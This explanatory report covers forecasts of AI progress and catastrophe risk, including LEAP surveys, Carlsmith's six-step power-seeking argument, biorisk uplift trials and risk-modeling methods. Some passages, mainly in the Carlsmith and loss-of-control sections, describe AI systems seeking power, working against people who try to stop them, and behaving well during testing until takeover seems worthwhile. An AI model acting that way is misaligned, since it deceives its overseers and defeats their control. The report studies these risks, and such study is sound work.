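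The table combines figures from Todd with forecasts from LEAP's eighth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about progress than most members. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

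| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
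| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

When the survey opened on 20 April, the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organization METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which almost reached the level that experts had forecast for December.

Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue was $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment. Unlike most forecasters, AI company leaders slightly overestimated the pace of progress. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months ahead took six to eighteen months. Their record is better than the superforecasters',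 but they have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress whether or not it is coming.

Todd's comparison is less rigorous than the XPT's. Todd chose which forecasts to include, some of the older ones were rough statements about trends, and 2026 was not yet over. But the errors on mathematics and programming are so large that a different selection of forecasts would still have shown failure in those areas.

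### The Millennium Prize problems

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and the least optimistic gave about 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 put the chance of a solution that year at 5%.

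The LEAP forecast gave the event a 60% chance, which looks respectable given that it happened, but its timing looks worse. A 60% chance over the fifteen years to 2040 is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. Most people expect AI to improve, so they would have given the first year or two a lower chance than that. A question with a distant deadline can therefore hide a large error about speed, which matters to a government deciding how soon to act.

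### How LEAP's forecasters have changed their minds

The eighth LEAP survey, from April and May 2026, repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists used a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the two groups.

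On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do. Their median forecast for when an AI model would be able to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

In the same survey, the median year by which most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. AGI here meant a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

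Panelists gave these years on the assumption that AGI will arrive before 2100, which the median panelist in each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so their unconditional forecast reaches 50% around 2057. The survey closed four months before the Navier–Stokes solution, and the forecasts may have changed since.

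### Why have so many forecasts been too low?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail on it. Superforecasters' habit of starting from a slow base rate is one likely reason. That habit was usually sound in the XPT, where individuals did no better than a rule that forecast no change, but AI was an exception. Abandoning slow base rates everywhere would probably have improved forecasts on AI but worsened them on most other questions, including those on climate technology.

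Forecasters could have followed trends instead, but they would have had to choose which one. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow down again, and often chose a number halfway between the two outcomes. This was reasonable given the uncertainty, but progress continued at the faster rate.

Todd also misread the trend's shape. If a test score tends to double, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects two more points each period would predict 12% after four more periods, while continued doubling gives 64%. Doubling must stop before 100%, but this mistake alone can produce errors as large as those on FrontierMath. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards.

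The number of failed forecasts exaggerates the evidence against the forecasters. The four AI outcomes in the XPT were not independent, because better language models raised the scores on all three tests and probably helped with the olympiad too. Multiplying the probabilities as if the outcomes were independent would favor the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, but if all four had exactly the same cause, they would count as a single surprise and favor the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

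When one cause drives many questions, unlikely outcomes tend to occur together, so bad luck could explain much of the apparent failure. Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain. People also remember the 5% forecast about the Millennium problems because it went wrong, and this selection makes the overall record look worse.

Repeated underestimates of AI progress are harder to attribute to luck when forecasters have had a chance to adjust. The XPT's participants underestimated AI progress in 2022, LEAP's did so in 2025, and by May 2026 a new forecast was nearly out of date before the survey had closed. If each of the three rounds had been equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of all three being too low would be one in eight. That is weak evidence alone, but the errors were also large. Most plausibly, AI kept improving faster than its earlier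 history suggested, and forecasters kept giving that history too much weight. This is a reason to shift current forecasts of AI capabilities somewhat toward faster progress. The case for a similar shift is weaker for technology in general, where the million-question study found that probabilities were too high.

### Does underestimating capabilities mean underestimating danger?

Most accounts of an AI catastrophe involve systems more capable than today's. Forecasters who give a low risk because they think such systems are unlikely this century should raise their estimates if progress is faster than expected. Earlier arrival also leaves more years in which something could go wrong. Suppose that dangerous AI, once it arrives, brings a constant 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk by 2100 is about 3.9% if it arrives in 2060 and about 6.8% if it arrives in 2030, so a thirty-year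 error in the arrival date would change the risk by less than a factor of two.

The same error may also affect forecasts of AI progress and of human survival. Someone who underestimated AI progress by relying on a past when change was slow may be relying on the same past when judging that humanity will survive. The XPT's superforecasters were further off than the experts about AI progress and also gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. But their estimates for nuclear war were lower by a similar ratio, so their views on AI progress can't fully explain why they gave lower estimates for AI.

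More capable AI models do not automatically have larger effects on the world. AI test scores rose much faster than forecasters expected, but economic output and employment changed as little as they had predicted. Businesses need time to adopt new tools, and people may also have time to notice and fix dangerous behavior. This is less reassuring for a catastrophe that AI causes by acting on its own, because such a system would not need to wait for businesses to adopt it.

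The effects of AI also depend on politics and culture, which people with good records on AI capabilities have predicted less well. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, gives the example of *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier forecast of the coming years of AI. It correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and that models would write notes to themselves while working on a problem. Most of its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions failed. Someone who accurately forecasts what AI can do may therefore still be wrong about how governments will respond, and that response could make a catastrophe more or less likely.

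How much to raise a risk estimate depends on why it was low. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that very powerful AI will exist by 2100 and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it does. Ignoring other routes to catastrophe, the total is 0.6%, and becoming certain that powerful AI is coming would raise it to 2%. But the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly every important intellectual field by 2100, and their median estimate of existential catastrophe was still only 0.12%. Becoming certain that AI would do so would raise that estimate only to about 0.13%.

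Faster progress could still change such a skeptic's estimate because it leaves less time to prepare. Someone who expected several decades of safety research before powerful AI, and now expects only a few years, should probably assign a higher chance to catastrophe once powerful AI arrives, though no question resolved so far shows how much higher.

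## Can a catastrophe be broken into steps that can be forecast?

Two people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and 20% can't tell from those numbers where they disagree. One remedy is to list the steps that must come before the catastrophe, estimate the chance of each, and multiply. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control of AI systems that seek power.

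The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system with a badly chosen goal might seek them and work against anyone who tried to stop it.

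### Six steps to disempowerment

The table gives the six steps, all by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

| Step | Original estimate | Ten points higher | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 58% |
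| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 75% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 13% | 1% |

The original six numbers multiply to 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith gave the third step only 40% because ordinary testing should reveal many dangerous systems before anyone uses them, although developers train AI by rewarding good behavior and don't directly control its goals. On the fifth step, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than disempowering everyone.

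Small changes to the probabilities of the steps can greatly change the total. Raising each by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives a total of about 13%, while lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. Two people who differ by no more than twenty points on any step can therefore differ eightfold on the total. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

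In 2023, Good Judgment Inc. asked superforecasters to review the argument and estimate the same steps. Their estimates for the first three steps multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his, but their estimates for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for his. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about what happens once dangerous systems are in use, which the overall estimates of 1% and 5% don't show. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration similarly expected powerful AI but not a disaster.

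Part of the gap is over whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which isn't a forecasting question because no observation by 2070 would settle it. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that it would be one. Someone might think it wouldn't be because AI systems could create a good future after taking over.

The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. This can happen when a group pools its estimates for each step separately. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Their totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging each step first gives 50% for both steps and a total of 25%. Working out each person's total before pooling avoids this problem.

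### Do long chains make disasters look too unlikely?

The superforecasters also answered two more direct questions. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their answer to the six-step version. The longer period accounts for some of the difference, but critics of long chains would expect the six-step version to give a lower figure.

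Their main complaint is that a chain covers only one route to the disaster. An AI system might seize power without meeting all three parts of the definition, or a laboratory might build one out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. People could also use obedient AI systems to do terrible things. If the listed route has a 5% chance and the others together add 3%, a reader who takes the 5% for the whole risk will badly underestimate it.

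People may also treat the steps as less connected than they are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI turns out to be very hard to control. If it does, each of three steps toward disaster has a 90% chance, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

A careful forecaster would reach a probability of about 36% for all three steps by estimating 50% for the first, 82% for the second once the first has happened, and 89% for the third once both have. This requires imagining a world in which the first two steps have happened and asking what else would probably be true there. Many people will leave their later estimates too close to 50%.

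Long chains have a further problem if people dislike giving very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step can't give more than about 35% to a chain of ten steps or 12% to a chain of twenty, however strong the evidence.

Carlsmith raised all these worries himself. He accepted that 5% was a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would have added a percentage point or two for the routes he had left out. But he pointed out that some events do require many things to happen, and that a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly can easily overlook this. As a check, he shortened the argument to three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. The match is weak support for his estimate, since he already knew the answer from the longer version.

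Another reviewer, who thought the six-step version understated the risk, also used three steps but gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of about 77%. So people can still disagree widely when the chain is short. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically sound, but errors come from the probabilities people assign and the routes to catastrophe they leave out. It makes sense to ask the same people for both a chain and a direct estimate, and to find out why if the two differ.

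### Finding the questions that matter

The six steps are too loosely worded to score, as their author, Carlsmith, acknowledged. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked which events in the next few decades would most change someone's estimate of the risk. They call the result a conditional tree. It starts from today's estimate, branches on whether each event happens, and gives a revised estimate at the end of every branch. One expert proposed as an event the arrival of an AI system of the kind the six steps describe. The team turned this into a question about whether, by 2030, Carlsmith will be at least 90% confident that such a system exists.

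To build the trees, the team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions. The team wanted events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change the interviewee's estimate. The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all doubtful that AI would cause extinction, spent about a minute on each question and then about twenty minutes on each one in a shorter list.

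As in the adversarial collaboration, the researchers valued a question by how much its answer should lower a person's expected logarithmic penalty. For a forecast of p, that expected penalty is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Dividing the reduction by the expected penalty before the answer is known gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer should remove. This share can be compared between people who start from very different estimates.

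One superforecaster put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.1%. The same forecaster saw a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would seriously restrict many people's lives, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. If that happened, the forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10%. To be consistent, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.05% if it did not happen.

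| Situation | Chance | Extinction estimate | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before knowing the answer | | 0.1% | 0.0079 |
| The event happens | 0.5% | 10% | 0.3251 |
| The event doesn't happen | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.0043 |

The last two penalties, weighted by their chances, average 0.0059, so the answer should remove 0.0020 of the original 0.0079, or about 25%. The expected reduction is this large because half the forecaster's total risk comes from futures in which the event happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). By contrast, if an event had a 50% chance and would raise the estimate only from 0.1% to 0.11%, learning whether it happens would remove less than 0.1% of the uncertainty.

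McCaslin and colleagues compared their interview questions with popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by about 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, based on the superforecasters' answers (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The most informative popular question, on whether OpenAI would announce a solution to aligning superintelligence, removed an average of 0.28% of the uncertainty. Popular questions about AI's skill at chess and filmmaking removed almost none.

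The question about restricted lives averaged 3.55%, the highest of any with a 2030 deadline, but nearly all of that came from the one superforecaster described above. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. That is still higher than the figure for any popular question, so the advantage over popular questions doesn't depend entirely on one person. This advantage is also less surprising than it sounds, because forecasting sites choose questions that people want to answer, and few of those are meant as warning signs of something else.

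The team also surveyed eleven experts, who were much more worried about AI, though each answered only some of the questions. The most informative question for them was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that was both highly capable and apparently aligned. Learning the answer would remove 14.7% of their uncertainty on average, but only 0.37% of the superforecasters'. The experts expected questions about 2050 to 2070 to remove an average of 5.9% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.63% for questions about 2030, which is discouraging for anyone who wants an early warning.

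Several events together could have a much larger effect. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four possible events, including the restrictions on people's lives and an AI disaster that kills over a million people. On average, they put the probability of extinction at 0.94%, rising to about 10% if all four events happened and falling to about 0.3% if none did. One person's estimate of 4.2% raised that average considerably, but the exercise suggests that watching a group of warning signs is more useful than looking for one decisive sign.

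### How much could AI add to the risk of an epidemic?

Biological weapons are a better subject for conditional forecasts, because researchers can test some of the abilities that an attacker would need. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which AI models had reached certain abilities by early 2026.

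The experts' median forecast was initially 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some other AI abilities had effects of similar size, and the skilled forecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level on this test only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, which concerned written answers about creating biological threats.

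There is some evidence that the experts' estimate for 2028 has not risen to about 1.5%, as their conditional forecasts implied it would. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people a similar question after o3 had passed the test. The median answer was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion in damage. These were different people, so the comparison is loose. But when the experts made their conditional forecasts, they may have assumed that an AI model that passed the test could also guide a beginner through the work, and o3 passed without anyone having shown that it could.

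Active Site, a nonprofit, then tested that ability directly in a randomized trial. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025, a few of which had their biological safeguards removed.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
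| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group of forecasters had expected AI to help, but it made no significant difference. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, though the groups were so small that the gap could be chance. The trial's percentages correspond to about five successes in one arm and four in the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Newer models may also help more.

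After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who took a second survey lowered their estimates of a major outbreak, nine raised them and the rest did not change them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the median would rise to 0.7%. These forecasters expect a fivefold improvement in laboratory skill to roughly double the risk, which seems reasonable because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

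Participants in the 2025 study also estimated the effect of safeguards. In one scenario, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. Participants then assumed that AI companies would keep their most capable models closed and protect them against users who try to get around their safety rules, and that the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The median fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase. This estimate assumes that governments and companies adopt the measures and make them work, and does not include how likely that is.

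### Building a risk model from expert estimates

A quantitative risk model estimates each part of a harmful event separately. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert judgment to estimate the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. It estimates that the annual chance would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped an extra tenth of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them to plan an attack. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-point increase gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends as much on the assumed death toll as on the help from AI. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates.

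In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a general method that they have tested mostly on cyberattacks. They first choose a scenario, defined by the type of attacker, the target and the means of attack. They then multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

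Suppose 200 criminal groups each try a certain attack five times a year. To succeed, they must enter a company's network (50%), take over its important systems (20%) and stay hidden until the damage is done (80%). These chances multiply to 8%, so 80 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. At $1 million each, the successful attacks cost $80 million a year. If AI raises the chance of taking over the systems from 20% to 40%, the cost doubles. If it instead raises the chance of staying hidden from 80% to 100%, the cost rises by only a quarter. Breaking the attack into steps therefore shows which kind of help from AI a company most needs to prevent.

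Records can supply some of these numbers, and experts have to estimate the rest. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate.
2. The experts compare their estimates and discuss why they differ.
3. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. Analysts combine the second estimates mathematically.

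The discussion lets people share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and the private estimates make it harder for one confident person to decide the group's answer. But unlike a forecasting tournament, the protocol doesn't by itself identify which experts have been accurate in the past.

The experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws a random value from each range, multiplies these values together, and repeats this many times. The spread of results supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance that damage will exceed $1 billion this year". Regulators in other industries already set limits in this form. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

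The experts also estimate how each quantity would change if an AI model reached a given score on a relevant test, so analysts can update the risk estimate when a new model comes out without surveying the experts again. The weakness is that a high score may not reflect practical ability, as with the virology test, where a high score did not mean that AI could help novices in a laboratory. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little data on harm caused by AI to check their risk models against. Cyberattacks offer a partial check, because if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, something in the risk model is wrong.

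### Why loss of control is harder to model

The method comes from industries that know a lot about how their machines fail. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study to estimate the chance of a reactor disaster by combining the chances of smaller failures. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this works when engineers can list the possible failures in advance. Engineers can't list them for general-purpose AI systems, which people use in many settings and whose reasoning is hard to inspect. The EU's code of practice for such systems calls for "state of the art" risk modeling, but there is no agreement on what that is.

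These problems affect every kind of AI risk, but several are worse for loss of control. Analysts of cyberattacks have many past incidents to study. Analysts of biological attacks have very few, but they can test some steps in a laboratory, and the rarity of attacks limits how high the risk can have been. Analysts of loss of control have no past catastrophes to count, and nobody can safely test the final steps by letting an AI system try to take power.

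The attacker is also different: a model of cybercrime involves people with fairly well-understood aims who use AI as a tool, but in a loss of control the attacker is the AI system itself, and its aims are among the things analysts don't know. The system might choose a route that nobody had listed, and change its plans when people blocked the first one. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

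Test results are harder to interpret for the same reason. A system that must be deployed to achieve its goals has a reason to behave well during testing, and may keep doing so for years, until seizing power seems worth the risk. Analysts would therefore see a clean record from either a safe system or a dangerous one that was waiting.

Multiplying the number of attempts by a success rate can also mislead when the attempts have a common cause. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI system, and each has a 0.1% chance of seriously misbehaving in a given year. If the copies fail independently, there is a 63% chance of at least one incident each year, and people will have many chances to learn from small failures. If all the copies share one hidden flaw, there is a 99.9% chance that none misbehave and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do at once. Both cases average one failure a year, but only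 the second could plausibly end in catastrophe.

Jackson and colleagues say that experts dispute both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the numbers in them, and they limit their work to certain parts of the loss-of-control problem. Murray and colleagues have tested their method on cyberattacks but not yet on loss of control, which they also intend it to cover. Modeling narrower events, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers, seems more promising because researchers can measure some of the abilities involved. For the whole path to catastrophe, giving a range of probabilities is more honest than giving a single figure. Murray and colleagues describe one approach that sorts risks into broad bands spanning orders of magnitude, which suits an estimate that ranged from 1% to 40% when its author varied the steps.

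## What do recent estimates of AI catastrophe say, and why do they differ?

Nobody has a tested model of how people might lose control of AI, so most published estimates of AI catastrophe come from asking people for a probability. Recent answers range from well under 1% to about 50%, and much of that variation is due to people answering different questions.

### What the LEAP panel expects

The most systematic recent estimates come from LEAP, a panel due to run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Its experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions as the experts, roughly once a month, and explain their forecasts in writing. Because many of the same people answer each time, the institute can distinguish changes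 in opinion from changes in the panel's membership.

The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked experts how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe. The median answers were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These figures imply a fairly steady risk of about 0.07% a year until the end of 2030, 0.09% a year over the next two decades and 0.06% a year after that. Individual experts may well expect one especially dangerous decade, but if they disagree about which one, the yearly risk implied by the medians will still look steady.

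The survey also asked experts to estimate the risk assuming a certain speed of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and 1%, 5% and 10% in the rapid one. The rapid estimate is about twelve times the slow one for 2030 but only five times for 2050 and 2100, perhaps because AI that develops slowly until 2030 could still catch up later.

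In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and force governments to act.

The panel thinks a much smaller disaster is likely. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance of a large harm event by 2050, experts 62% and the public 35%, with the threshold set at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They named deliberate use of AI as a weapon and transport accidents less often.

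So superforecasters were more worried than experts about the smaller event, although in the XPT they had been much less worried about catastrophe. The institute's summary of the ninth survey gives catastrophe medians only for experts, so it doesn't show whether that gap has narrowed. LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% from AI experts in the XPT. If superforecasters still gave about 2%, as they did in 2022, the experts' estimate would now be a little over twice theirs instead of nearly six times. But LEAP has a different panel, with economists and company staff as well as AI scientists, so its lower figure doesn't show that any expert has become less worried.

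### A study with a lower bar

Experts in MIT's survey gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the survey used a lower threshold for catastrophe than LEAP's did. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons before revising their own. The 272 participants completed three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT, they included professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies.

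Each expert rated only risks within their expertise. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. The top level included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the average expert put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% from AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% from people using AI for weapons or cyberattacks. The average estimate for false information was 12.8%, though it seems unlikely to kill a million people directly. With "pragmatic" safeguards, the first two figures fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

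These estimates cannot be combined as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, would plausibly count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But if most of the estimates reflected the same few disasters, the combined probability might be little higher than the largest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that a catastrophe is likely.

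### What individuals have said

According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Dario Amodei gave his 25% estimate in September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, and his answer covered a broader outcome, things going "really, really badly". A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which specializes in precise questions, described his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, a more precise claim than he had made.

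Paul Christiano gave several numbers within about a week in November 2026:

- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate for a takeover within a year.
- Over three years, he put the chance of a takeover near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).
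- He saw "maybe 20 percent" as the chance that within a year misaligned AI will leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally (Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved*).
- He saw a 1 in 3 chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*).

Someone could quote any of these figures as "Christiano's p(doom)". They are consistent because the 20% covers more than a takeover and the 1 in 3 concerns what AI could do, not what it will do. Two months earlier, he had described only a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term, without giving a number (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

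Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The definition doesn't include mass death, but Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as thinking it "reasonably likely many people would die" during such a transition.

Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% is easier to interpret because it specifies both the event (the death of all humans) and the deadline (ten years). *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) contrasts such figures with the caution of Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". By that account, Hinton's 10% is closer to a refusal to rule something out than to a forecast.

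### How nuclear war compares

Experts have studied nuclear war for eighty years, but as with AI, there are no past catastrophes of the relevant kind from which to calculate a rate. In October 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 151 nuclear experts and superforecasters. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people by 2045.

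That is more than twice the 2% that LEAP's experts gave for an AI catastrophe by 2050, but an AI catastrophe in LEAP's sense would have to kill about eighty times as many people, so the figures don't show that nuclear war is the greater danger. LEAP's question about catastrophe from any cause is a better comparison because it uses the same threshold as the AI question. The median expert gave 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, roughly double the figures for AI alone. LEAP's experts therefore seem to consider AI about as dangerous as nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes combined.

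The share of this century's total catastrophic risk that experts attribute to AI depends heavily on how fast AI develops. The typical expert put it at about 30% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 67% if it is rapid. Experts also disagreed about how to divide the risk, with some thinking AI would soon play a part in any conceivable catastrophe and others seeing the older dangers as largely separate.

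| Source | Date | Respondents | Event | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | May–June 2026 | Experts, median | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | May–June 2026 | Experts, median | The same, if AI progress is slow | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
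| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | May–June 2026 | Experts, median | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 1%; 5%; 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute (AIRO) | September 2026 | Four AI models, median | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | May–June 2026 | Experts; superforecasters; public, medians | AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62%; 70%; 35% |
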